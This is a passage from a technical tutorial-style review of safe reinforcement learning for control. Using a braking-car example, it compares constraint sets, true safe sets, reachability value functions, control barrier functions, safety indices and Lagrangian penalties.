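# What a learned policy's constraint satisfaction shows about the true safe set in barrier-based safe reinforcement learning

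## The constraint, the true safe set and the set a policy keeps safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the system is in some state x (for a vehicle, its position and speed), the controller applies an action u, the system moves to a next state x′, and the controller receives a numerical reward. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the policy to satisfy a constraint, such as keeping a car from hitting the obstacle in front of it. Many of its methods come from control theory, including barrier functions and safety indices, which are functions of the state that the controller must keep at or below zero.

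The problem is hard because a state can satisfy the constraint now even when no policy can avoid violating it later. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time. Anyone who judges a policy from test runs therefore has to distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now, the states from which some policy could satisfy it forever, and the states from which the tested policy does so.

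A state x obeys the constraint if and only if h(x) ≤ 0, where h is the constraint function. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) seek a policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards under deterministic dynamics xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), subject to h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every time step t = 0, 1, 2, …. This is stricter than the usual requirement in safe reinforcement learning, which caps the expected sum of costs along a trajectory. Yu and colleagues object to the usual requirement because a sum spreads the danger of a single moment over the whole trajectory, even though a collision can happen in a single moment.

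### A car that can only brake

Yang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a car heading for a stationary obstacle, a problem small enough to solve by hand. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The action is an acceleration between −10 m/s² and 0, so the car can brake or coast but not speed up. The constraint function is h = −d. The reward at each step is minus the square of the acceleration, so braking always lowers the reward, and a policy trained on reward alone would learn never to brake.

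Every state in the box with d from 0 to 10 m and v from 0 to 10 m/s obeys the constraint. In continuous time, a car at speed v under full braking travels v²/(2 × 10) = v²/20 metres before it stops, so it can stay clear of the obstacle forever exactly when d ≥ v²/20. The states that fail this test fill an area equal to the integral of v²/20 from 0 to 10, which is 16.7 out of 100. So the car can stay safe from 83.3% of the box, while in the other 16.7% it obeys the constraint now but can't avoid a collision. For example, a car 4 m away at 10 m/s hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start.

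*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, derives the same parabola for a robot facing a wall and calls the doomed states "inevitable collision states". The derivation keeps the braking limit as a parameter, and halving that limit doubles the doomed region even though the obstacle and the constraint function stay the same.

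### Four sets and what contains what

The braking car already involves several different sets of states:

- The constraint set C holds every state with h(x) ≤ 0.
- The true safe set S holds every state from which at least one policy keeps h ≤ 0 for ever.
- The safe set of a policy, S(π), holds the states from which π itself keeps h ≤ 0 for ever.
- The learned safe set L holds the states that a trained function labels safe, usually those where its value is at most zero.

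When transitions are random, the definition of "keeps" must specify a probability. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) requires probability one, so S excludes a state from which every policy has a one-in-a-million chance of eventually violating the constraint.

The first three sets are nested, with S(π) ⊆ S ⊆ C. If π satisfies the constraint forever starting from x, then some policy does, so x is in S. If some policy satisfies it from time 0 onwards, then h(x) ≤ 0 at time 0, so x is in C. Yang and colleagues prove these inclusions in a more general setting, where the designer may train the policy against a substitute constraint that is at least as strict as h at the current step.

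Policies differ in how much of S they keep safe, from a set of zero area to all of S. A policy that always brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, and its safe set covers 66.7% of the box. One that never brakes is safe only when the car is already standing still, which is a set of zero area. A policy that brakes fully from the start keeps all of S safe, and so does one that coasts until d has shrunk to v²/20 and then brakes fully. These last two policies have the same safe set but collect different rewards.

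A single policy can cover the whole of S. From any state in S, some policy satisfies the constraint forever. Its first action leads to a state from which it continues to satisfy the constraint, so that state is also in S. Choosing such an action at every state in S gives one policy that never leaves S. S is therefore control invariant, meaning that every state in it has an action that keeps the next state in it. It is also the largest control invariant set inside C, because a policy that stays in any such set satisfies the constraint forever, so the set must lie within S.

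Because S(π) lies inside S, a policy can show that a state is in S but not that it is outside S. If π really keeps the constraint forever from x, then x is in S, whatever π was trained on. If π crashes from x, then x is outside S(π) but may still be in S. For example, the car that brakes at 5 m/s² crashes from 7 m at 10 m/s, though full braking would have stopped it with 2 m to spare. Training changes S(π) but not S. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy on the braking task with a constraint that looked ten steps ahead, the region it kept safe was small after 10 iterations, and the policy crashed from the high-speed states. By iteration 10,000, the region had grown close to the true safe set.

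The learned safe set L is the set of states that the trained function marks as safe. Without a proof, no containment is guaranteed between L and C, S or S(π). L can even be smaller than S and still contain states from which every policy crashes. Suppose that training the car produced the rule "safe if d ≥ 0.4v". The rule accepts 80.0% of the box, while 83.3% is truly safe. The line d = 0.4v crosses the parabola at 8 m/s. Below that speed, the rule rejects states covering 4.3% of the box from which the car could have stopped. Above it, the rule accepts states covering 0.9% of the box from which the car cannot stop in time, such as 4 m away at 10 m/s.

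Real networks err in both directions too. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) train one network to judge safety for many obstacle layouts, and write that such a network's approximation error "carries no preferred sign". They also recall a classical theorem that does guarantee containment. In terms of h, the theorem requires two things of a function W of the state and the remaining time: W must nowhere be smaller than h, and wherever W is at most zero, some control must keep it from rising as time passes. From every state that W labels safe, the system can then satisfy the constraint until the time runs out. Jang and Xiao train their network towards these two conditions but explicitly do not claim that the trained network satisfies them.

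Wang and Zhang prove a containment for their own method, assuming that transitions are deterministic and that a classifier overestimates by less than its acceptance threshold at every state the previous round of learning retained. The proof depends mostly on the classifier assumption, which test data can check only at the sampled states, although the theorem requires it at every retained state.

Some containments follow from the form of the learned function alone. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* builds several of its learned functions as the distance to the obstacle minus a non-negative network output. With the sign of h used here, that is h plus a non-negative term. Such a function can never label safe a state that already violates the constraint it was built on, however badly the network fits. This usefully guarantees L ⊆ C, but it does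 not guarantee L ⊆ S, because a network that outputs zero everywhere would label all of C safe, including states from which no policy can avoid a violation.

### The true safe set as a level set

One way to pin S down is to look at the worst moment of the future. For a policy π, let V(x, π) be the largest value that h takes along the trajectory starting at x, and let V(x) be the smallest such value that any policy can achieve:

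V(x, π) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(xₜ), and V(x) = min over π of V(x, π).

This is the reachability value function, which Yu and colleagues call the safety value function. A trajectory satisfies the constraint throughout exactly when the maximum of h along it is at most zero, so S(π) is the set where V(x, π) ≤ 0 and S is the set where V(x) ≤ 0. The maximum includes the current state, and V(x) is the value under the best policy, so h(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ V(x, π) at every state. Therefore S(π) is contained in S, and S is contained in the set where h(x) ≤ 0.

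For the car in continuous time, V = −d + v²/20. At 4 m and 10 m/s, h is −4 but V is +1, because the model lets the car pass through the obstacle and it stops one metre beyond the front. At 7 m and the same speed, V is −2, because the car stops two metres short of the obstacle. V exceeds h by the braking distance v²/20, which a distance measurement leaves out.

The states from which the smallest achievable violation count is zero also form S. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this in two steps. If V(x) ≤ 0, some policy has no violations. Conversely, if the smallest achievable count is zero, then h never exceeds zero along the corresponding trajectory, so V(x) ≤ 0. Both functions identify S, but their values differ. For a car at 10 m/s, the count is zero at both 5.1 m and 9 m, whereas V is −0.1 at 5.1 m and −4 at 9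 m. For this reason, Yang and colleagues judge the reachability function better suited to constraints that measure a continuous quantity such as distance.

The value function also satisfies a one-step equation. The worst moment from now on is either the present or the worst moment from the next step on, so V(x, π) = max{h(x), V(x′, π)}, and for the best policy V(x) = max{h(x), min over u of V(x′)}. Methods that learn V from sampled transitions start from this equation.

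### The true safe set as the end of a shrinking sequence

The other route to S works on sets directly. Start with K₀ = C. Then discard every state that has no action leading into K₀, and call what remains K₁; discard from K₁ every state with no action leading into K₁, and so on. With Pre(K) for the set of states that have an action into K, the rule is

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ).

Kₖ is the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint now and for the next k steps. The recursion is another form of the one-step equation. If we start with h in place of V and apply the equation k times, Kₖ is the set of states where the result is at most zero.

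The car example shows how the sequence converges. Yang and colleagues simulate the car in steps of 0.1 s, and it moves through each step at the speed it had at the start of that step. At 10 m/s, the shortest distance in K₀ is 0 m. In K₁ it is 1.0 m, because braking cannot affect the distance covered in the first step. It then rises to 1.9, 2.7, 3.4, 4.0, 4.5, 4.9, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 m in K₂ through K₁₀. It stays at 5.5 m in later sets because ten steps of full braking bring the car to rest.

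The sequence ends at 5.5 m, not the parabola's 5.0 m, because each cut in speed takes effect one step late in the simulation. The true safe set depends on the model of the dynamics, including its time step, so it covers about 80.8% of the box for the simulated car and 83.3% in continuous time. The difference is small, but Yang and colleagues use −d + v²/20 as the reachability function for the stepped car. At 5.2 m and 10 m/s, that formula gives −0.2, which counts as safe, but the car will overrun by 0.3 m.

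The sequence need not stop after finitely many steps, and the claim that its limit is S needs a proof. A state that remains after every round has, for each k, an action leading into Kₖ, but the action may differ with k. Wang and Zhang show that one action works for all k if the constraint set is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transitions vary continuously with state and action. The limit is then the largest control invariant subset of C, which may be empty. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) counts the empty set as control invariant, so that the definition still holds for a task in which no state can be kept safe.

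Each Kₖ contains S, and if the recursion stops early, the set still includes doomed states whose violation lies more than k steps ahead. Yang and colleagues observed the effects of this in model predictive control, where the controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. With a short horizon, the controller found acceptable plans from states that were already doomed. It also braked too late from states that were not doomed, so the set it kept safe in operation was smaller than S. As the horizon grew, the set of states with acceptable plans shrank and the set kept safe grew. At ten steps both nearly coincided with S, as expected from the ten rounds of the recursion.

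For two state variables, a computer can run either calculation on a grid. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* puts the practical limit at five or six. Beyond that, researchers mostly train a function to approximate V and have no exact S to compare it with.

### Rival names

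The names for these sets vary between papers, and "safe set" is the most confusing because it has two meanings. Yu and colleagues use it for the constraint set, as do Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026) also uses it this way, for the states that meet the specification. Other authors use it for a set that the controller can keep the system inside. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) uses it for the set that a barrier function describes and that the controller must keep the system inside. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the "constraint set", which does not account for the controller's limits, from the "safe set", which does.

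The car 4 m away at 10 m/s is inside the safe set in the first sense but outside every safe set in the second. "The policy never left the safe set" may therefore mean only that the policy has not violated the constraint so far, or that from every state it visited, some policy could avoid ever violating it.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the term "unviability kernel" for all states outside the true safe set, from which failure is unavoidable. *ConDR* (2026) learns reachability functions over a fixed time horizon and uses the term "backward reachable tube" for the states from which failure within that horizon is unavoidable.

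| Set | Name elsewhere | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | safe set | Yu and colleagues; Hao and colleagues |
| Constraint set | constrained set | Yang and colleagues |
| Constraint set | instantaneous safe set | Wang and Zhang |
| True safe set | largest feasible set | Yu and colleagues |
| True safe set | maximum endlessly feasible region | Yang and colleagues |
| True safe set | viability kernel | *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*; *Safe Value Functions*; Wang and Zhang |
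| True safe set | maximal safe set | *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* |
| Policy's safe set | feasible set of a policy | Yu and colleagues; Hao and colleagues |
| Any control invariant subset of the constraint set | safe set | *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* |
| States outside the true safe set | unviability kernel | *Safe Value Functions* |

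Sign conventions also differ. Much of the control literature treats non-negative values as safe, and work on barrier functions often uses h for the barrier function itself. A reader comparing formulas from two papers has to check what h stands for and which sign means safe.

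## Constraining a policy with a barrier function or a safety index

Computing the true safe set exactly is impractical for most systems, but a controller can ensure safety without it by keeping the system in any control invariant set inside the constraint set. Control barrier functions and safety indices both define a set with a formula and turn the requirement to stay inside it into an inequality on the next action. How well this works depends on whether the set is actually control invariant and how much of the true safe set it covers.

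### The barrier condition

A control barrier function B gives every state a number, and its level set, the states with B(x) ≤ 0, is the set to protect. Yang and colleagues define B in discrete time by two properties:

- Wherever h(x) > 0, B(x) > 0 as well.
- At every state x, some action leads to a next state x′ with B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function whose value never exceeds its argument in magnitude. The usual choice is to multiply by a constant between 0 and 1, also written α, which turns the inequality into B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x).

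Suppose B(x) ≤ 0 and the policy picks an action that satisfies the inequality. B can then rise by at most |B(x)|, so B(x′) ≤ 0. The next state is therefore also in the level set, and the same argument applies at every later step. Since h is never positive where B ≤ 0, the constraint holds at every step. The level set is therefore a control invariant subset of the constraint set, and the true safe set S contains every such subset. So a valid barrier function certifies part or all of S, and no state outside it.

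The proof needs the inequality only at states inside the level set, and many authors require it only there. In continuous time the inequality is Ḃ ≤ −α(B), so B cannot increase on the boundary, where B = 0. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes the level set's control invariance, which follows from the inequality alone, from its safety, which also requires the set to lie inside the constraint set.

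For the braking car, Yang and colleagues use B = −d + kv². A car that brakes at a constant rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so choosing k means assuming a braking rate of 1/(2k). This rate is 1 m/s² when k = 0.5 and 10 m/s², the car's actual limit, when k = 0.05.

### The safety index

The definition of a barrier function gives no recipe for finding one. A safety index does come with a recipe, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed in 2014. It adds to the constraint function a weighted sum of its time derivatives,

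φ = h + k₁ḣ + … + kₘh⁽ᵐ⁾,

with enough derivatives for the action to affect φ̇ directly. The weights must make all roots of 1 + k₁s + … + kₘsᵐ real and negative. The designer may also replace the leading h by another function that is at most zero on exactly the same states, which bends the boundary of the level set. The policy then has to satisfy

φ(x′) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where η ≥ 0 is the amount by which φ must fall per step when it is positive.

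If φ(x) ≤ 0, the right-hand side is zero, so φ(x′) ≤ 0 and the state stays in the level set. If φ(x) > 0 and η > 0, φ falls by at least η per step until it reaches zero, which takes at most ⌈φ(x)/η⌉ steps. We also need h to stay at or below zero. If φ includes one derivative of h, then φ = h + k₁ḣ with k₁ > 0. When h = 0, φ ≤ 0 implies ḣ ≤ 0, so h cannot rise through zero. The protected set is therefore the set where φ and h are both at most zero. The argument about h assumes continuous time, so it holds only approximately in a simulation with finite steps.

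For collision avoidance the index often takes the form

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ + kv,

where d_min is the smallest permitted distance, v is the speed of approach, σ is a small margin, and n and k set the shape of the boundary. Under full braking at rate b, φ changes at the rate ndⁿ⁻¹v − kb. For the level set to be invariant, this rate must not be positive on the boundary, where dⁿ = σ + d_minⁿ + kv. Substituting for d and inserting the top speed v_max gives the design rule that Yang and colleagues quote from earlier work:

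n(σ + d_minⁿ + kv_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ b / v_max.

The right-hand side contains the action limit. A car with weaker brakes or a higher top speed needs a larger k, which shrinks the level set. For the car in the tutorial, b and v_max are both 10, so the left-hand side can be at most 1.

### How a candidate function fails

According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finding a valid barrier function under bounded actions is the main challenge, and using it afterwards is comparatively easy. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives two common reasons why the obvious candidate, the constraint function itself, fails: high relative degree and limited actuators.

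The relative degree of a function is the number of times it must be differentiated with respect to time before the action appears. For the car, h = −d. Its first derivative is the speed, which the brakes cannot change instantly, and its second derivative is the acceleration, which is the action. So h has relative degree two. In the simulation with steps of 0.1 s, the next distance is d − 0.1v whatever the controller does. With B = h and α = 0.1, the barrier inequality reduces to v ≤ d, which does not contain the action. At 8 m and 10 m/s, the inequality fails for every action, although the car could easily stop. High-order barrier functions and safety indices both avoid this problem by including the speed in the function.

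Even with a speed term, the level set can include unsafe states if the car's brakes are too weak. On the boundary of −d + kv², the car has to brake at 1/(2k) or more to keep B from rising. With k = 0.04 that is 12.5 m/s², which the car cannot deliver. The level set therefore includes states where a crash is certain, such as travelling at 10 m/s when the obstacle is 4 m away.

An invalid function can also fail when every state it labels safe is truly safe. This happens for the safety index with n = 2, k = 5, σ = 0.12 and d_min = 0, one of the settings in the tutorial. At 10 m/s the boundary of its level set lies at about 7.1 m, and the car needs only 5.5 m to stop. But after one step of full braking from that boundary, φ is positive and no action satisfies the inequality. The induction fails at that step, so we can't infer what a policy built on the inequality will do next. An invalid function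 therefore certifies nothing. Its level set may overlap S heavily or even lie inside it, but that has to be proved separately, and the policy still has no rule for staying in the set.

### Correcting actions or constraining the training

One way to use a barrier function in reinforcement learning is to leave the policy alone and correct its actions as it proposes them. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, solve a small optimisation problem at every time step. It looks for the smallest correction that, added to the proposed action, respects the action limits and satisfies

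B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x) + ε.

The slack ε ≥ 0 allows for states where no action satisfies the inequality without it, and the objective penalises it with a weight of around 10¹². The method is restricted to barrier functions that are linear in the state apart from a constant, and to dynamics in which the action enters linearly. The constraint is then linear in the correction, so a standard solver is fast enough to run in the control loop. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, estimates the unknown part of the dynamics, and the constraint includes a margin for that uncertainty.

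If the slack is zero throughout the level set, the corrected controller keeps the level set invariant with a probability that the width of the uncertainty margin determines. Cheng and colleagues also work out what happens otherwise. Subtracting ε/α from both sides of the inequality gives

B(x′) − ε/α ≤ (1 − α)(B(x) − ε/α),

which is the barrier condition for a shifted function. So if no state in the larger set B ≤ ε/α needs more slack than ε, that larger set is invariant. The price can be high. With α = 0.1, a slack of 5 cm expands the set by 50 cm, possibly past the constraint.

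In simulations of an inverted pendulum and of cars following one another, Cheng and colleagues' method stayed safe throughout learning and needed far less data than standard algorithms. However, this safety result applies to the controller with its corrections. The learned policy alone may have a much smaller safe set, and tests with the correction switched on cannot show how small. One version of the method also uses the corrections to guide exploration, so that the policy does not keep proposing actions that the optimisation has to correct.

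The alternative is to impose the barrier inequality on the policy during training. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) do this in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, partly because action filters can produce jerky motion. They sample stored past states, predict where the current policy would lead from each one, and penalise the policy through multipliers wherever the inequality fails. A second set of constraints pushes the system towards a target state. When no action can satisfy both kinds of constraint, a backup controller takes over and prioritises the barrier inequality. The method caused fewer violations than the baselines in two simulated tasks.

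Training the policy on the inequality removes the need for an optimiser at run time, but also removes the check at each step. The policy may violate the inequality where training fell short or at states that training did not sample. So even if B is valid, the policy's safe set may be smaller than the level set of B that the certificate covers.

### The braking experiments

Yang and colleagues' tutorial tests barrier functions and safety indices with two controllers on the braking car, where the true safe set is known. The first controller uses model predictive control (MPC) with a ten-step plan and imposes the function's inequality only on the current and next states. The second is a policy network trained by reinforcement learning. Training raises the expected reward at states inside the level set. At states outside it, training lowers the function's value at the next state.

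With k = 0.5, the barrier function protects the states with d ≥ v²/2. In the box with d and v from 0 to 10, this region has an area of 29.8, about 36% of the true safe set's area of 83.3 in continuous time. With k = 0.05, B equals the reachability value function, and the protected region is the whole true safe set S. For MPC, the states from which the controller could satisfy the inequality at the current step matched those from which it could keep satisfying it forever. The policy trained with k = 0.05 came close to the same set by iteration 10,000.

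Yang and colleagues chose α = 0.1 empirically and note that they did not check the barrier condition. A short calculation shows that, for k = 0.05, the condition fails near the boundary in the stepped simulation. At speeds of 1 m/s or more, one step of full braking raises B by exactly 0.05. The inequality allows B to rise by at most a tenth of the margin −B, so no action satisfies it once the margin is below half a metre. A band that narrow would be hard to see in a plot ten metres wide. Adding v/20 to B accounts for the one-step delay, and full braking at whole-number speeds then leaves the new function unchanged.

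For the safety index, Yang and colleagues fixed σ = 0.12 and d_min = 0 and varied n and k. Along the boundary, speed grows with the square of the distance for n = 2, linearly for n = 1, and with the square root for n = 0.5. Only the square root matches the physics of braking. With n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the margin σ reduces the level set to 79.5% of the box, all within the 80.8% that is truly safe for the stepped car. Yang and colleagues describe this level set as equal to the true safe set. With n = 2 and k = 5, the left-hand side of the design rule is 2.8, above the limit of 1, and the set that MPC actually kept was smaller than the level set.

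The table compares these settings with two others, where k is about as small as the design rule allows for that exponent. The shares are areas in the box, relative to the continuous-time S.

| Function | Parameters | Valid in continuous time | Share of S in the level set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d + kv² | k = 0.5 | yes | 36% |
| −d + kv² | k = 0.05 | yes | 100% |
| Safety index | n = 0.5, k = 0.23 | yes | 95% |
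| Safety index | n = 1, k = 1 | yes | 59% |
| Safety index | n = 2, k = 40.1 | yes | 10% |
| Safety index | n = 2, k = 5 | no | 63%, none of it certified |

A poor choice of exponent therefore loses far more of the true safe set than a slightly cautious k does. With n = 2, no value of k that satisfies the rule covers more than about a tenth of that set.

The reinforcement learning runs also show that passing a one-step check early in training can be weak evidence of safety. At iteration 10 under the safety index, the policy satisfied the inequality for the next step from a much larger region than it could keep safe. A fast car deep inside the level set passes such a check because it cannot leave the set in one step. Under the barrier function, the two regions nearly coincided throughout training because the barrier inequality also limits how fast B may rise. A fast car that does not brake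 therefore fails the check long before it reaches the boundary.

### Two kinds of conservatism

With k = 0.05, the barrier function and the reachability value function have the same formula and the same level set. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the controller under the barrier constraint started braking well before the boundary, while the controller under the reachability constraint drove less cautiously.

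The two constraints differ in what they permit inside the set. When the car is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, B = −5. The reachability constraint only requires the next value to be at most zero, so the car may coast for roughly another 5 m. The barrier constraint with α = 0.1 requires the next value to be at most −4.5. Coasting would bring it to −4, so the car must brake immediately at about 5.1 m/s², even though it still has a 5 m margin.

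A barrier function can therefore be "conservative" in two ways. A larger k makes it exclude states from which the car could have stopped, as happens at k = 0.5, and a smaller α makes it slow the car inside the set. With k = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the function excludes only a narrow band of stoppable states, created by the simulation's time step, but it still slows the car. At α = 1 the barrier inequality becomes B(x′) ≤ 0, which is exactly the reachability constraint, and the slowing disappears. Measuring only the size of the set will miss a badly chosen α, while reward alone doesn't show which parameter to change.

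*Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a remedy only for the slowing near the boundary. An "optimal-decay" barrier function lets the optimiser choose the decay rate together with the action, with a penalty for departing from a reference value. The controller can then approach the boundary faster when the task requires it, but the level set stays the same.

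Slowing inside the set does not always reduce reward. The braking task penalises the square of the acceleration. If the car above coasts to the boundary and then brakes fully for ten steps, its squared accelerations add up to 1,000, compared with a little over 500 if it brakes at each step only as hard as the barrier inequality requires. The late braking comes from a planner that looks only one second ahead and so does not account for the hard stop. On a task that rewards speed, braking late would earn more reward.

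### Learning the function

Hand-tuning works for the car because its stopping distance has a simple formula. Ma and colleagues address systems whose dynamics are unknown, where the designer has neither a valid safety index nor a policy that satisfies it. They learn both at once. The index keeps the form σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ + kv, and training adjusts σ, n and k to minimise the average amount by which the policy breaks the safety-index inequality:

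J(φ) = E[ max{0, φ(x′) − max{φ(x) − η, 0}} ].

The policy changes fastest, a network of state-dependent multipliers more slowly, and the index parameters slowest, so that the policy has time to adapt to each index. If a well-adapted policy still breaks the inequality at some state, then probably no action satisfies it there and the index needs to change. Ma and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum. Minimizing the loss is not enough to ensure a useful index, because a function that is negative everywhere also brings the loss to zero but classifies every state as safe. The fixed form of φ has to rule such functions out.

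They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles. It was the only method compared that reached zero violations in every environment. The plain distance function d_min − d did worst on safety, as its relative degree would suggest, and a hand-made index with n = 2 failed where the obstacles were larger. In the goal-reaching tasks, the learned index achieved its safety with some loss of reward.

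Ma and colleagues also counted how often the policy violated the safety-index inequality, which is a better test of validity than counting collisions. The count fell close to zero for the learned index but stayed positive for the distance function and the hand-made index. On a simple collision-avoidance task, they computed the largest invariant set numerically and compared three slices of it with the indices' level sets. The hand-made index included states from which a collision was unavoidable. The learned index's set lay inside the true safe set in all three slices but did not fill it. Ma and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the limited range of shapes that three parameters can describe and partly to the influence of the reward. These results are good evidence that training removed the dangerous errors, though only at the states the policy visited and in the slices they plotted.

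A neural network can represent more shapes, but it needs examples of safe and unsafe states. *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the small level sets of earlier learned barrier functions to inaccurate labels, which came from expert demonstrations or from the constraint function. Demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited, and the constraint function labels a car safe until it crashes, even if the crash was already unavoidable.

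Feasible region iteration produces the labels by learning S first. It uses a constraint decay function F(x) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a constant just below 1. If the violation never comes, N is infinite and F is zero. The function satisfies a one-step equation that a learner can fit from sampled transitions,

F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x′),

where c(x) is 1 if the state breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The algorithm alternates between finding the region that the current policy keeps safe and changing the policy to expand that region. The final region supplies the labels for the barrier function. In the experiments the method had near-zero violations and rewards comparable to or higher than those of the baselines.

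How clearly F separates safe from doomed states depends on the policy. With γ = 0.99, a fully braking car at 4 m and 10 m/s crashes on the sixth step, so F = 0.94. Every doomed car crashes within ten steps under full braking, so F is either zero or at least 0.90. Under a policy that never brakes, however, a car moving at 0.1 m/s towards an obstacle 10 m away takes about a thousand steps to hit it. F is then about 0.00004, which would be hard for a network to distinguish from zero.

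Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume even less prior knowledge. They observe that many barrier-based methods assume a known barrier function and that most use some model of the dynamics. Their method learns both, using a sensor that marks nearby states as safe or unsafe. Because the dynamics are random, the barrier inequality holds only on average, and the theory bounds the probability of leaving the level set within a fixed number of steps. This is weaker than invariance, which covers all future time.

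### Whether barrier methods are inherently conservative

In a second experiment in the tutorial by Yang and colleagues, a unicycle has to get past a round obstacle. The barrier function covers a much smaller set than a neural network's learned reachability function, and some trajectories that start outside the barrier function's level set still avoid the obstacle. Yang and colleagues conclude that hand-written functions of this type are more conservative than learned reachability functions. They add that barrier functions and safety indices offer no general method for finding the largest set.

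But the unicycle's barrier function starts from a clearance of 0.7 m, while the constraint requires only 0.5 m, and its set grew as k fell. Part of the gap therefore comes from the designers' choice of parameters, as it does for the car with k = 0.5.

The barrier condition itself does not require the set to be small. The reachability value function V from the previous section satisfies the condition everywhere in S. Its one-step equation implies that some action leads to V(x′) ≤ V(x). Inside S, V(x) is at most zero, so V(x) ≤ (1 − α)V(x), and the barrier inequality holds for every α between 0 and 1. So whenever S is not empty, it has an exact barrier function, which means the method is not inherently conservative.

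The claim is mostly right about practice. Computing the exact function means solving the reachability problem, which the designer wanted to avoid. A designer who writes down a simple formula instead may pick a family that contains nothing close to V, as with the safety index at n = 2, and tuning cannot fix that.

Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, start from a deliberately cautious hand-written function and train a network to estimate the correction that would make it exact. In their simplest test, the true speed limit was 3 m/s and the hand-written function enforced 2 m/s. The corrected function recovered a limit close to 3 m/s, except near the two ends of the route, where the training data contained no speeds near the limit. In a second test, balancing a ball on a beam, they varied α's continuous-time counterpart after training. Larger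 values brought the system closer to the boundary, and all the trajectories they tried stayed safe. The method needs an accurate model of the dynamics. Because the correction gives up the hand-written function's guarantee, they suggest penalising errors that label unsafe states as safe more heavily than the reverse.

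## Constraining a policy with Lagrangian penalties

Lagrangian methods need only a signal that shows when the constraint is broken, not a valid barrier function or safety index. They subtract a penalty for violations from the reward and adjust the weight of that penalty during training. The trained policy's guarantees depend largely on whether the method uses one weight for the whole task or a separate weight for each state.

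### One limit on the average cost

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem in which every step produces a cost as well as a reward. Here the cost c(x) is 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. Let J(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards and J_c(π) the expected discounted sum of costs, both averaged over the starting states. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ η,

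where η is now the cost limit, not the required decrease of a safety index. Designers often derive η from a tolerable rate of violations. If violations occur evenly over time at a rate p per step, their discounted sum is p/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, convert a limit of 10% of steps into η = 10.

The Lagrangian combines the two sums by means of a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

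L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − η).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If J_c(π) exceeds η, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If J_c(π) is within the limit, the lowest value the opponent can reach is J(π). The policy with the best worst case is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. Algorithms approximate it by alternating two updates:

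1. Change the policy to increase J(π) − λJ_c(π).
2. Set λ ← max{0, λ + β(J_c(π) − η)}, where β is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The multiplier can settle only where the cost equals the limit, or at zero if the cost stays within the limit without a penalty.

### Why an average picks out no set of states

A simplified version of the braking car shows what this constraint does not determine. The car starts at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate b, chosen between 0 and 10 m/s². It stops after 50/b metres, and its squared acceleration, integrated over time, is 10b, so stopping within d metres lowers the reward by at least 500/d. The starting distance is 6, 7, …, 15 m with equal probability, and the car can stop from all ten distances. A crash has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting.

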